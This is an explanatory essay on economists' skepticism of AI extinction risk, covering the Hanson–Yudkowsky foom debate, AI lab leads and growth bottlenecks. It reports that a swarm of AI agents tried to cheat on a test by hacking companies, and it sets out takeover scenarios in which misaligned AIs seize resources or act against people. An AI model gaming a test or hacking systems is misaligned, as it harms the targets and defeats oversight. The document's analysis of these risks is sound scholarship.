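# Market-oriented economists' skepticism of AI doom and their policy conclusions

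## The economists, and the argument for AI doom that they dispute

Robin Hanson, Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan are economists at George Mason University who favor free markets and distrust heavy regulation. All three have written about artificial intelligence (AI) for years and doubt that it is likely to destroy humanity. They also oppose strong precaution, which means restricting a technology because its possible harm is grave, before anyone has shown that it causes harm. Other economists, including John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution and the newsletter writer Noah Smith, have made some of the same arguments, though Smith has since changed his mind on many points.

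AI doom, the outcome these economists doubt, means that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person predicting it, called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research. By September 2026 the worry had reached national politics. In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith describes how a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that the industry might destroy the human race, and how Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then called for a coordinated slowdown. Smith also cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent. The average answer was 15 to 20 percent.

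### The argument in four steps

Writers tell the story in many versions, but most of them share four steps.

1. AI systems come to exceed humans at most tasks, including the task of designing better AI.
2. People find it hard to set the goals of these systems and hard to check them, so some powerful systems pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. One such system, or many together, gains the means to act on those aims: money, computers, machines, influence over people.
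4. Humans are in the way, or no longer matter, and they lose control of the future or die.

Step 1 often comes with the claim that if AI can improve AI, each improvement might hasten the next. A rapid climb of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. Hanson and Yudkowsky have long argued about a special case called "foom," or local takeoff, in which the explosion happens inside a single project that quickly outgrows the rest of the world. Foom is not strictly necessary for doom, but it makes step 3 much easier to believe, since no rival could stop a lone project with a huge lead.

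Step 2 concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose effective goals differ from those its makers or owners intended. A system must first have goals in some real sense. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the reasons believers offer for expecting this, though she does so to look for holes in the argument. First, companies will pay for systems that pursue objectives because such systems are useful. Second, training may produce goal-directed behavior even when nobody asks for it. Third, according to "coherence arguments," roughly, an agent whose choices contradict one another does worse by its own standards, so a system with some goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently.

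Step 3 raises the question of how software could hurt people. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, February 2026), Smith argues that an AI could not do without people until it could run the mines, refineries, chip factories, data centers and robot factories it would need to reproduce itself. He thinks that is some years away. Killing people would be easier than replacing them, however, and Smith worries far more about engineered viruses. Step 4 concerns motive, and it does not require the AI to hate people. In the standard thought experiment, an AI assigned to make paper clips turns everything, including people, into paper clips.

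The four steps form a chain, so the probability of doom by this route is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier ones have happened. For illustration, someone who gives every step 80 percent arrives at about 41 percent, and someone who gives every step 50 percent arrives at about 6 percent. A skeptic can therefore reach a much lower probability by moderately doubting every step, without refuting any of them outright. Yet 6 percent is still a horrifying chance of extinction, and it is within the range that the median researcher gave. A skeptic who also opposes precaution can argue either that some step is very improbable, as Hanson mostly does, or that a probability like this does not settle what governments should do, as Cowen and Cochrane tend to argue.

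### Hanson, Cowen and Caplan

Before he became an economist, Hanson spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, and he has degrees in physics and philosophy as well as a doctorate in social science. He is a pioneer of prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of "ems," emulations of human brains that run on computers.

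Hanson expects machines to become important, and he accepts step 1 in the long run. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply to him, quotes his forecast that within the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. An economy that doubled every three months would be sixteen times larger after a year.

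Hanson doubts steps 2 and 3. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette, he argues that innovation has seldom been lumpy, meaning concentrated in a few large jumps. On his reading of history, most progress has been the sum of many small gains by many innovators, so he expects many organizations to supply many AIs of similar ability. These organizations choose what their AIs do, test them in odd situations, and bear most of the losses when something goes wrong. He compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners. Economists treat such cases as examples of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe what they do. He puts the probability of foom at much less than one percent, in a passage reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum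 post *What are reasonable AI fears? by Robin Hanson, 2023*.

Hanson's position complicates step 4. He allows that AIs might gradually come to hold most of the wealth and that humans might no longer be central to running civilization. Many of his critics count that as doom. It isn't clear that he does, as long as the AIs earned their positions under the rules we now use to decide which people run things. The usual definition of doom includes both extinction and loss of control, and Hanson's dispute with the worriers about loss of control is as much about values as about probabilities.

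The position of Cowen, who co-founded the economics blog *Marginal Revolution*, is harder to identify. Shortly before GPT-4's release in March 2023, he told an interviewer, in remarks that appear in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, that he had never found the scenario of AI destroying the world convincing. He argued that AI could not interact with the physical world in the necessary way and that it was "a predictive language model" that did not think. These arguments mainly dispute step 3 and partly step 1, and they depended on what chatbots could do at the time. Smith gave similar reasons for his own skepticism in 2023, and now says he failed to foresee AI that writes and runs software by itself.

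Cowen's later case relies less on such limits. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, reposted the EconTalk podcast's description of an episode with him. It says he argued that the worriers needed to make a more convincing case and were too ready to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. This argument draws on the idea of radical uncertainty, also known as Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, meaning ignorance so deep that nobody can give reliable probabilities. If the future is uncertain in that sense, the inputs to the multiplication above are made up. Cowen does not think AI is trivial. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay from March 2023, he wrote that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble without radical technological change.

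He does doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a summary of a talk in which he says "human bottlenecks" would let AI raise economic growth only from about 2 percent a year to about 2.5. A bottleneck, or weak link, is a task that limits total output however much the other tasks improve. Software may take minutes to write, but if a regulator needs two years to approve the product, the product takes two years. At 2 percent growth an economy doubles in about 35 years, and at 2.5 percent in about 28, both far longer than Hanson's few months.

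Caplan disputes step 1, at least for the coming decades. In Caplan (2017), he called Yudkowsky's worry "fanciful" and bet against him on the survival of the world. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had earned a D on his labor economics midterm, he wrote in *AI Bet!* that enthusiasm for AI looked to him "more like a mass hysteria than a sensible reaction," and he bet money on AI's future exam grades. He argued from a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases, and estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he likens AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

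The base rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Caplan offers no data for the 95 percent, and a reader objected in the comments that anyone who follows the rule will be right nearly every time but miss every technology that matters. Even if the figure is correct, it leaves a one-in-twenty chance, which is large when the worry is extinction. The D is also outdated. Smith (2026) pointed out in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that AI was getting A's in graduate classes.

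### Others who share part of the case

Smith has moved away from the skeptics' position. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith 2025), published that December, he wrote that he was not very afraid of superintelligent AI and that a species too frightened to invent anything new would be choosing stagnation. He had also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see more advantage in peaceful coexistence than in genocide, which denies step 2. Two months later he was much more worried, mostly about a human terrorist using AI to design viruses. That scenario does not require an AI with misaligned goals, so arguments that AIs will obey their users do not address it. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing AI development would probably help.

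Cochrane mostly does not address the four steps. On the Cato Institute's *AI* podcast of July 2026, he called for waiting until harms appear and dealing with them then, as the airline industry did with safety. Before anyone regulates, he wants to see a market failure, meaning a specific reason why voluntary exchange produces a bad result, and evidence that regulation would fix it. He argued earlier, in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*, that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy." This approach works best for harms that arrive in small amounts and leave time for correction. By comparing AI to airlines, Cochrane assumes that AI's harms will be like that, which is what the worriers dispute. Arnold Kling, who used to blog with Caplan, shares the group's general distrust of regulators.

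| Economist | Step denied or doubted | Main argument | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Steps 2 and 3 (unintended goals; means to act on them) | Many competing suppliers, under law and customer pressure, improve AI gradually | No moratorium; liability, perhaps with compulsory insurance, where failures could hurt outsiders |
| Cowen | The certainty of the whole chain; in early 2023, step 3 (means to act) | Worriers have not made their case, and human bottlenecks slow the effects | Continue development; avoid handing new powers to the state |
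| Caplan | Step 1 (AI exceeds humans), for some decades | New technologies usually disappoint and spread slowly | Little or no regulation; public bets to test forecasts |
| Cochrane | No single step; he denies that vague risk justifies acting in advance | Regulators cannot steer what nobody yet understands | Wait and see; show a market failure first |
| Smith, until 2025 | Step 3 (means to act), then step 2 (hostile goals) | Chatbots only talk; a very intelligent AI would choose coexistence | Do not refuse new technology out of fear |
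| Smith, in 2026 | None outright | AI could help someone create a catastrophic virus | Secure biology laboratories; slow AI development |

The economists in the table disagree more than it suggests. In July 2026 Cowen signed *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement warning of an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. The statement is about the economy, not extinction, but it is consistent with his forecast of half a percentage point of extra growth only because the signatories wrote "may" and "could." Cochrane said on the Cato podcast that he was "a little embarrassed for my fellow economists" who had signed. He and Smith also disagree about the AI companies' motives. Cochrane suspects that firms ask for regulation to shut out competitors. Smith replies, in effect, that a slowdown would let those competitors catch up, so the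 companies' fear is probably sincere.

The group does not represent economists in general. More than 200 people initially signed the July statement, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported two days later that the number was approaching 2,000. Cochrane's essay in *The Digitalist Papers* is partly a reply to the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, whom The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* quotes as urging much more attention to how disruptive innovation could affect social and democratic institutions. Charles Jones of Stanford has built economic models of extinction risk and found that large spending to reduce it can be worthwhile. His economics is compatible with the skeptics', and Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety*, a newsletter's case for calm, uses his account of how bottlenecks limit an economy's output.

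### Terms from betting, finance and law

Economists of this school like to test beliefs with money. The break-even probability of a bet is the probability at which the bettor would neither gain nor lose money on average. If a ticket costs $20 and pays $100 when it rains, the break-even probability is 20 percent, and someone who buys it presumably thinks rain is more likely than that. Prices on large markets also give some evidence of what people believe. One such price is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation, so a loan at 5 percent earns about 2 percent when prices rise 3 percent. People who expect great riches soon, or an early death, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them a higher rate. Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make forecasts on which one could invest, Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive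 a downtick in A.I*.

Liability law could also help reduce the risk. Under ordinary negligence rules, an injured person must usually show that whoever caused the harm was careless. Under strict liability, the responsible party must pay however careful it was, as many legal systems already require of people who use explosives. Punitive damages exceed the victim's loss and are meant to deter. They matter for AI because a company that causes extinction will never face a lawsuit, so deterrence has to come from near misses, events that resemble the path to catastrophe but do limited harm. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, may be one. Smith describes it as a swarm of AI agents that tried to cheat on a test by hacking various companies, and Amodei gave it as one reason for his call to slow down. To set punitive damages for such an event, a court would have to estimate how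 likely it was to end in something far worse.

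## Why Hanson doubts that one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world

Much of Hanson's confidence about AI comes from his doubts about foom, the scenario in which one project quickly outgrows everyone else. He worked out these doubts in a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). They did not reach agreement and were still arguing about foom a decade later.

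### The 2008 debate

In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) summarizes it, the intelligence explosion begins once someone builds an AI that is better than humans at building AIs, and within perhaps weeks or even hours produces a system that can take over the world.

Yudkowsky thought a single project could outgrow the rest of the world because of "recursivity," his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Most firms have little of it. A company that invents a better drug gets richer, but its chemists don't get any smarter. A project that builds AI to design better AI gets a better designer each time it succeeds, so a small early lead can widen. Yudkowsky added that some gains are hard to share. Many firms can use a good design at once, but an AI that seized poorly defended computers across the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

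Hanson opened his argument with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools help people improve other tools, and occasionally a group of tools improves in a loop, each one speeding up work on the next. UberTool tells a venture capitalist that it has found such a group. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and come into the open only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three such loops in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

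The closest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. His team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and networked text. The team used its own tools to make better ones, as UberTool planned to do. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had traveled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools, he argued, also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

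Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, and that human brains took over the world because they were more so. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but does little to help an engineer think of the next invention. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence that a clever team with excellent tools won't far outpace its competitors, but weaker evidence about an AI that does the inventing itself.

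Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Leads widen when competitors start with very unequal resources, when past wins make future wins easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They narrow when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when firms must buy inputs from one another. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all its rivals on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less inequality between early movers and the rest. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily than it once did.

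He took this further in a 2013 post, "A History Of Foom," reproduced in Panickssery's *Our Future*, where he asked what caused the three great accelerations. Early humans pulled away from other animals when they became good enough at copying one another for useful behavior to accumulate. Farmers grew faster than foragers because long trade routes carried seeds and animals that other people had improved. Industry began with networks of amateur scientists who told distant farmers about their small trials. On this account, growth sped up each time because people found better ways to share innovations, so a project that hid its work would cut itself off from what drove every past acceleration.

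Some critics argue from the same history that starting small has not prevented a group from taking over. By one rough count, modern humans began as a few thousand people in part of East Africa, farming began among 100,000 to a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry began among a few million in Britain. All three then spread over most of the world. Hanson replies that large parts of the world grew together each time, and that no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. That is fair for farming and industry, which neighbors could copy, but the rise of modern humans counts against him, because the other human species have disappeared except for some of their genes. Three cases are also few to generalize from.

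### One project against everyone else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom revived the scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Hanson's reply is probably his best statement of the objection. He could not see how one project, starting with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could become better at innovation than everyone else combined while everyone else was also trying to improve.

If a project's ability grows at a rate *a* and the rest of the world's at a rate *b*, then after a time *t* the ratio between them has changed by a factor of e^((*a* − *b*)*t*), so the ratio changes only if the rates differ. If AI makes it easier to improve AI, and does so equally for the project and its rivals, both may grow very fast while the ratio stays the same. An intelligence explosion is therefore not enough for a foom, because the project must also keep gaining more from it than its rivals do.

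Hanson gave two reasons to doubt that one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. First, he argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of separate, well-made modules. There is no single place where a project could improve them all. He compared the idea of inventing superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a lone blacksmith could forge "industry" and then wave it about in the town square. Second, a project that keeps its innovations secret stops others from building on them, but it also gives up revenue that would help it grow.

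Hanson's argument depends on the feedback being nearly as strong outside the project as inside it, as it usually is when innovators sell what they make. But an AI company can use its best model for its own research before anyone else can buy it, and during that time the feedback is stronger inside. How much this matters depends on how long the company keeps the model to itself and how fast it improves in the meantime.

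Some market-minded economists are more skeptical than Hanson. A writer at Econlib, an economics blog, agreed that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. The writer argued that we learn more about the world by observing it than by imagining it. Hanson's position is more open to challenge because it depends on how the gains from AI spread.

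### What a foom needs

Hanson's 2017 post *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* sets out the scenario step by step, and his 2023 essay in Quillette adds conditions that would make it lethal. Taken together, they come to about seven:

1. One project finds a way to improve its AI that is far faster than any earlier method.
2. The method works across a very wide range of tasks.
3. It keeps working over many orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a tenfold gain.
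4. Nobody else finds or copies it in time.
5. The AI becomes an agent, which acts to achieve goals, instead of a tool that others control.
6. Its goals change radically while it grows.
7. Its owners, who have every reason to test and monitor such a profitable system, do not notice.

Hanson thinks that very lumpy advances, advances that help with nearly everything, and powerful technologies that stay secret for long are each quite rare, so a combination of all three must be rarer still. If each of the seven conditions independently had a 50 percent chance of holding, the chance of all seven holding would be about 0.8 percent. At 30 percent each, it would be about 0.02 percent. Hanson can therefore put the probability at much less than one percent without thinking any one condition absurd.

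However, giving each condition an 80 percent chance yields a combined probability of 21 percent, and critics doubt that the list is right. An AI whose goals were wrong from the beginning would not need them to change. Agency also does not look like much of an obstacle, since programmers already turn language models into agents by calling them repeatedly and letting them act on the results. Without the conditions on changed goals and agency, the remaining five at even odds give about 3 percent.

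Hanson also mentions that a project could outgrow the others without a brilliant discovery if its system reached a size at which some natural threshold or economy of scale gave it abilities out of proportion to its resources. His evidence about the size of inventions is less relevant to this possibility, because a project could reach that size through ordinary growth.

Multiplying seven estimates is correct only if the conditions are independent, or if each estimate already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that intelligence has a simple core which one team could discover. If it does, an improvement has an 80 percent chance of being large, and the same independent chance of being broad, lasting or secret. If it does not, each of these chances is 10 percent. Each property then has a 17 percent chance overall, and multiplying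 the four gives less than 0.1 percent. The actual chance of all four in this example is 4.1 percent, about fifty times higher, because the properties tend to occur or fail together.

An improvement to a general method of learning is broad by nature, and a very fast gain leaves rivals little time to copy it and owners little time to notice trouble. But these conditions can also be linked in ways that favor Hanson. Many teams look for broad improvements because they are valuable to everyone, so one team is less likely to have them alone. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. It proved useful for a very wide range of tasks, and every competitor could read about it.

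Hanson's estimate thus depends heavily on whether intelligence has a simple core of this kind. He thinks this is very unlikely, and he uses most of his historical evidence to explain why.

### How lumpy is innovation?

Lumpiness affects how much warning people get as well as who wins. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson supposed that human-level AI was two centuries away on average. If it arrived as one big lump, the chance of its arriving next year would be one in 200, which he granted was high enough to justify preparing now. If it arrived as the sum of many small gains, it would take two centuries, give or take perhaps 10 percent, and people could wait to prepare.

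His most concrete evidence comes from citations of research papers. His 2018 post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* cites an article in *Science* reporting that citation counts follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. The curve is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve. Most papers get few citations, and the most cited ones account for a relatively small share of the total. Hanson reasoned that if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers there should account for an unusually large share. He expected that they did not, and said that an unusual citation pattern in recent machine learning could change his mind.

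Hanson partly admits a weakness in this test. In a note added to the post, he considers whether citations track a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its contribution. If they do, the best paper of the year would get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a thousand times better, and every field would show the same curve however lumpy it was. He thinks this unlikely, but a measure that gives nearly the same result in every field may be poor at detecting differences. Physics produced the atomic bomb, which he accepts as a lumpy innovation, and it isn't clear that anyone could have foreseen it from citation counts. He suggests that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

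Hanson also cites studies of innovation, which generally find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. The best locomotives have not improved perfectly smoothly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. In a 2022 post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he argues that jumps in narrow fields average out over wider ones. A breakthrough in batteries adds little to total progress in energy, and mental tasks are a wider category than energy.

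If progress in a hundred fields comes from a hundred unrelated discoveries, the total is smooth, because the average varies only about a tenth as much as any one field. But if one discovery improves all hundred fields at once, the average jumps too. The argument therefore depends on whether intelligence has a simple core, and we can't learn that from the history of locomotives.

The atomic bomb shows how steady work can lead to a sudden result. As a reader of Hanson's 2018 post pointed out, many small improvements each added nothing to the yield of a nuclear device until, put together, they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson's own account of human origins seems similar. He writes that chimpanzees are pretty good at culture compared with most animals but not good enough to sustain its growth, and he believes that several modest changes to the brain were enough to get our ancestors past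 that threshold. If so, small changes in ability produced an enormous difference in power.

Yudkowsky also emphasizes the human case. In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the book's last chapter, he asks how much more mental work a system can do after investing mental work in improving itself. The evolution of the human brain suggested to him that the returns can be high. That bears on how fast AI might progress overall, which is a separate question from whether one project can keep the gains. Hanson said in 2019 that evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains would influence him. It is odd that he needs such evidence, because if modest differences were enough for humans to displace every rival, the lack of a major one offers little reassurance.

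Hanson's better answer is that several AI projects would probably approach any threshold at about the same time, whereas the other apes were much more than a few months behind humans. How much protection this gives depends on how closely the projects follow one another.

### AlphaGo Zero and the language models

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed every earlier version. Yudkowsky took it as strong evidence against Hanson, because the program improved very quickly without using any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many centuries. He wrote that one did not even need self-improvement "to get things that look like FOOM."

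Hanson replied that one large jump in AI progress, like one big earthquake, should not much change estimates of how often such events happen. Two large jumps in a row would be a stronger reason to revise those estimates. He later told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a large jump, but no more unusual than others in 70 years of computer science.

The comparison with earthquakes holds if people already know the distribution well, as seismologists do from long records, but nobody has a long record of approaches to human-level AI. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to the view that jumps like AlphaGo Zero come about once a decade, and 90 percent to the view that they come once a century. After seeing one in a given year, that person should give the once-a-decade view slightly more than even odds. Hanson can reply that the record since the 1950s already rules out the more extreme views, though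 this assumes that the next 70 years will resemble the last. AlphaGo Zero is also limited as evidence because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate unlimited practice by itself, which it cannot do for most of the tasks that firms pay people to perform.

In a podcast with Sam Harris, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's theory might not be shown wrong until it was too late, asking "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending." The complaint is reasonable about the theory as a whole but less fair to Hanson, who tried to name evidence that would change his mind when he proposed his citation test.

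Language models, which came to dominate the field a few years later, matched neither man's expectations well. Hanson had expected ability to come from many specialized tools that many firms made and traded. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) he welcomed a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to consist of many narrow services, such as translation or software testing, often from separate suppliers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that in deep learning a single system trained end to end usually beats one assembled from designed parts. Shah has turned out to be largely right. One chatbot now translates, writes programs and answers legal questions, skills that all came from the same training.

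That result favors Yudkowsky on whether general ability can come from one method. He has gone further, claiming that AI advanced even faster in the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson it would. But the new models learned from enormous quantities of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge. They also took vast amounts of computing, and no small team built one in secret. A commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post that scores the two men's predictions, suggested that developers gain little by joining one language model to another because most models trained on similar text and know the same things. Hanson thought knowledge would spread as firms traded pieces of software, but it has spread mostly through this shared training text.

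Drexler and Hanson also wrote about who would supply AI services. Hanson compared the fear of one all-powerful AI with the prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. He argued that firms grow large only where tasks need close coordination or are hard to buy by contract, and that most scholars no longer think unregulated firms would become huge. The evidence on AI suppliers is mixed. Several companies offer general chatbots, so there is no monopoly, but training the best ones costs so much that there are few suppliers.

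Hanson's record is worse on timing. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and he said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was close. Many such people now think it is. He could still be right about foom despite his mistake about speed, because progress can be quick and still arrive in small steps at several companies. But he based both forecasts on the same reading of history, so the failure of one should lower confidence in the other.

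### How large a lead would be enough

In 2022 Hanson wrote that recent machine learning systems seemed close to one another in ability, were improving gradually, and showed no inclination "to mount a coup." The remark about coups looks weaker since the attack on Hugging Face. His claim that rivals are close has held up better, for example when companies began to train models to reason.

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, and kept most of the details secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly on many math and coding tests, and let anyone download the model and read how DeepSeek had trained it. OpenAI had this broad and valuable improvement to itself for about four months. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, companies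 also leak knowledge to competitors when they sell access to their AI.

Four months matters more or less depending on the speed of progress. If ability doubles every *T* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lead is one doubling, so the leader is twice as able. A thousandfold lead takes about ten doublings, because 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. At that pace, the leader would have to be 40 months ahead. If AI research accelerates while the rival stays four months behind, the picture changes:

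| Time for ability to double | Doublings in four months | Advantage over a rival four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 times |
| 12 days | about 10 | about 1,000 times |

A lead that is harmless at the present pace could become decisive during an intelligence explosion, even if the rival follows the same path. Hanson would question the assumption that the rival stays four months behind. If the rival also uses AI for its research and can buy or copy the leader's results, the delay should shrink too. If it shrinks as quickly as the doubling time, the leader never gets more than a factor of two ahead. The danger is greatest when a company uses its best system internally and sells nothing, since the rival then has less to copy.

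The project's starting size also matters. Hanson defines foom as a small system becoming more powerful than the rest of the world put together. A project with a thousandth of the world's AI capacity would have to become about a thousand times more productive to match everyone else. A project with a tenth would need to become nine times more productive, which is a little over three doublings, or a lead of about 13 months if ability doubles every four months. In 2008 Hanson was arguing against the idea that a small team could do this, but the leading AI companies are no longer small. Their size also makes them easier for governments and competitors to watch, and both do.

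These calculations are rough, mainly because ability has no natural unit. Researchers can measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete or the cost of completing them, but a system that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as powerful. The example of o1 and R1 also compares only released products, so it leaves out any models the companies kept internal. One episode is not enough to establish that four months is the usual lead.

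### Smooth progress could still end badly

In a 2017 post, Hanson wrote that foom was society's main reason to worry about AI risk now, apart from a wish for the present generation to control future ones. He thought that without foom, law and competition could deal with AIs that escape their owners' control. When he polled his Twitter followers in 2023, most chose foom as their main fear about AI, though one critic remarked that this answer would also attract people who expected a slower disaster.

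Plenty of researchers worry about AI without expecting a foom. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who did not think foom highly likely but still thought it urgent to work on making AI systems share human aims. In Christiano's picture, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AIs that are good at achieving whatever is easy to measure. No one has a thousandfold lead over the others, and each step benefits those who take it. People gradually lose the ability to change course, and some of the AIs may then act together against them. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Christiano about how fast AI will advance, has described this as smooth growth leading to a smooth end of the world.

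Hanson replied that Christiano was describing an ordinary principal-agent problem and claiming that it gets worse when the agent is smart, which the economic literature does not find. Hanson told AI Impacts that Christiano denied meaning this and said he was worried about the distribution of wealth. This baffled Hanson, who could not see why AI should shift wealth more, or more suddenly, than other large changes do. They seem to have misunderstood each other. Christiano was concerned about who ends up holding resources and influence when AIs do most of the work, even if no particular AI steals from its owner.

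Smooth progress does give people time to notice problems. Hanson thinks ordinary testing of large computer systems would reveal disobedient AIs well before the end of the decade-long transition he expects. He extrapolates the length of that transition from the same three accelerations, so his estimate could be off by a wide margin. And if AIs do come to hold most of the world's wealth over ten years, their lawful owners and the courts will have to be strong enough to restrain them throughout that period and afterwards.

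## Bottlenecks, diminishing returns and the speed of an intelligence explosion

Even if no single project outgrows the rest, AI might speed everyone up at once and leave courts, companies and governments little time to react. Many economists doubt this will happen soon, because they expect the slow parts of the economy to hold back the fast parts and each discovery to take more research than the one before. Both arguments come from standard growth theory, so we can write them as formulas and see which numbers matter.

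### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe an economy full of weak links, or bottlenecks, with this formula:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

*Y* is total output and *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that people or machines do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential.

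Suppose σ is 0.5, so the inner exponent is −1, and there are 100 equally important tasks. Every task starts at 1, and the sum is divided by 100 so that output also starts at 1. If AI then does 90 of the tasks in unlimited quantity, the term for each of those tasks, 1/*Yᵢ*, falls to zero, and the average of all the terms falls from 1 to 0.1. Output is the inverse of that average, so it rises to 10 and stops there. If everyone who used to do the 90 tasks can learn the other ten, those ten get ten times as much labor and output reaches 100, which is an enormous but finite gain.

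Unlimited output on tasks that make up a share *s* of costs multiplies total output by (1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ − 1)), before any workers move to other tasks, where σ < 1 is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of costs that AI takes over without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50 percent | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |
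| 90 percent | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 99 percent | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so free and unlimited software would add little by itself. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Charles Jones's illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. That figure assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.2; if it were 0.8, output would be multiplied by 16. The argument therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly. Jones and Tonetti cite one study that puts the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.4 to 0.5, though the figure for tasks could be different.

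Computers are the best evidence that σ is below 1. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. Jones's slides for a talk on the same subject show that information technology's share of the economy's income has stayed small since 1985. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown a great deal.

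Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, connect this with Baumol's cost disease. When machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the slowly improving sectors come to dominate the economy. For example, as farming became far more productive, its share of output shrank toward zero.

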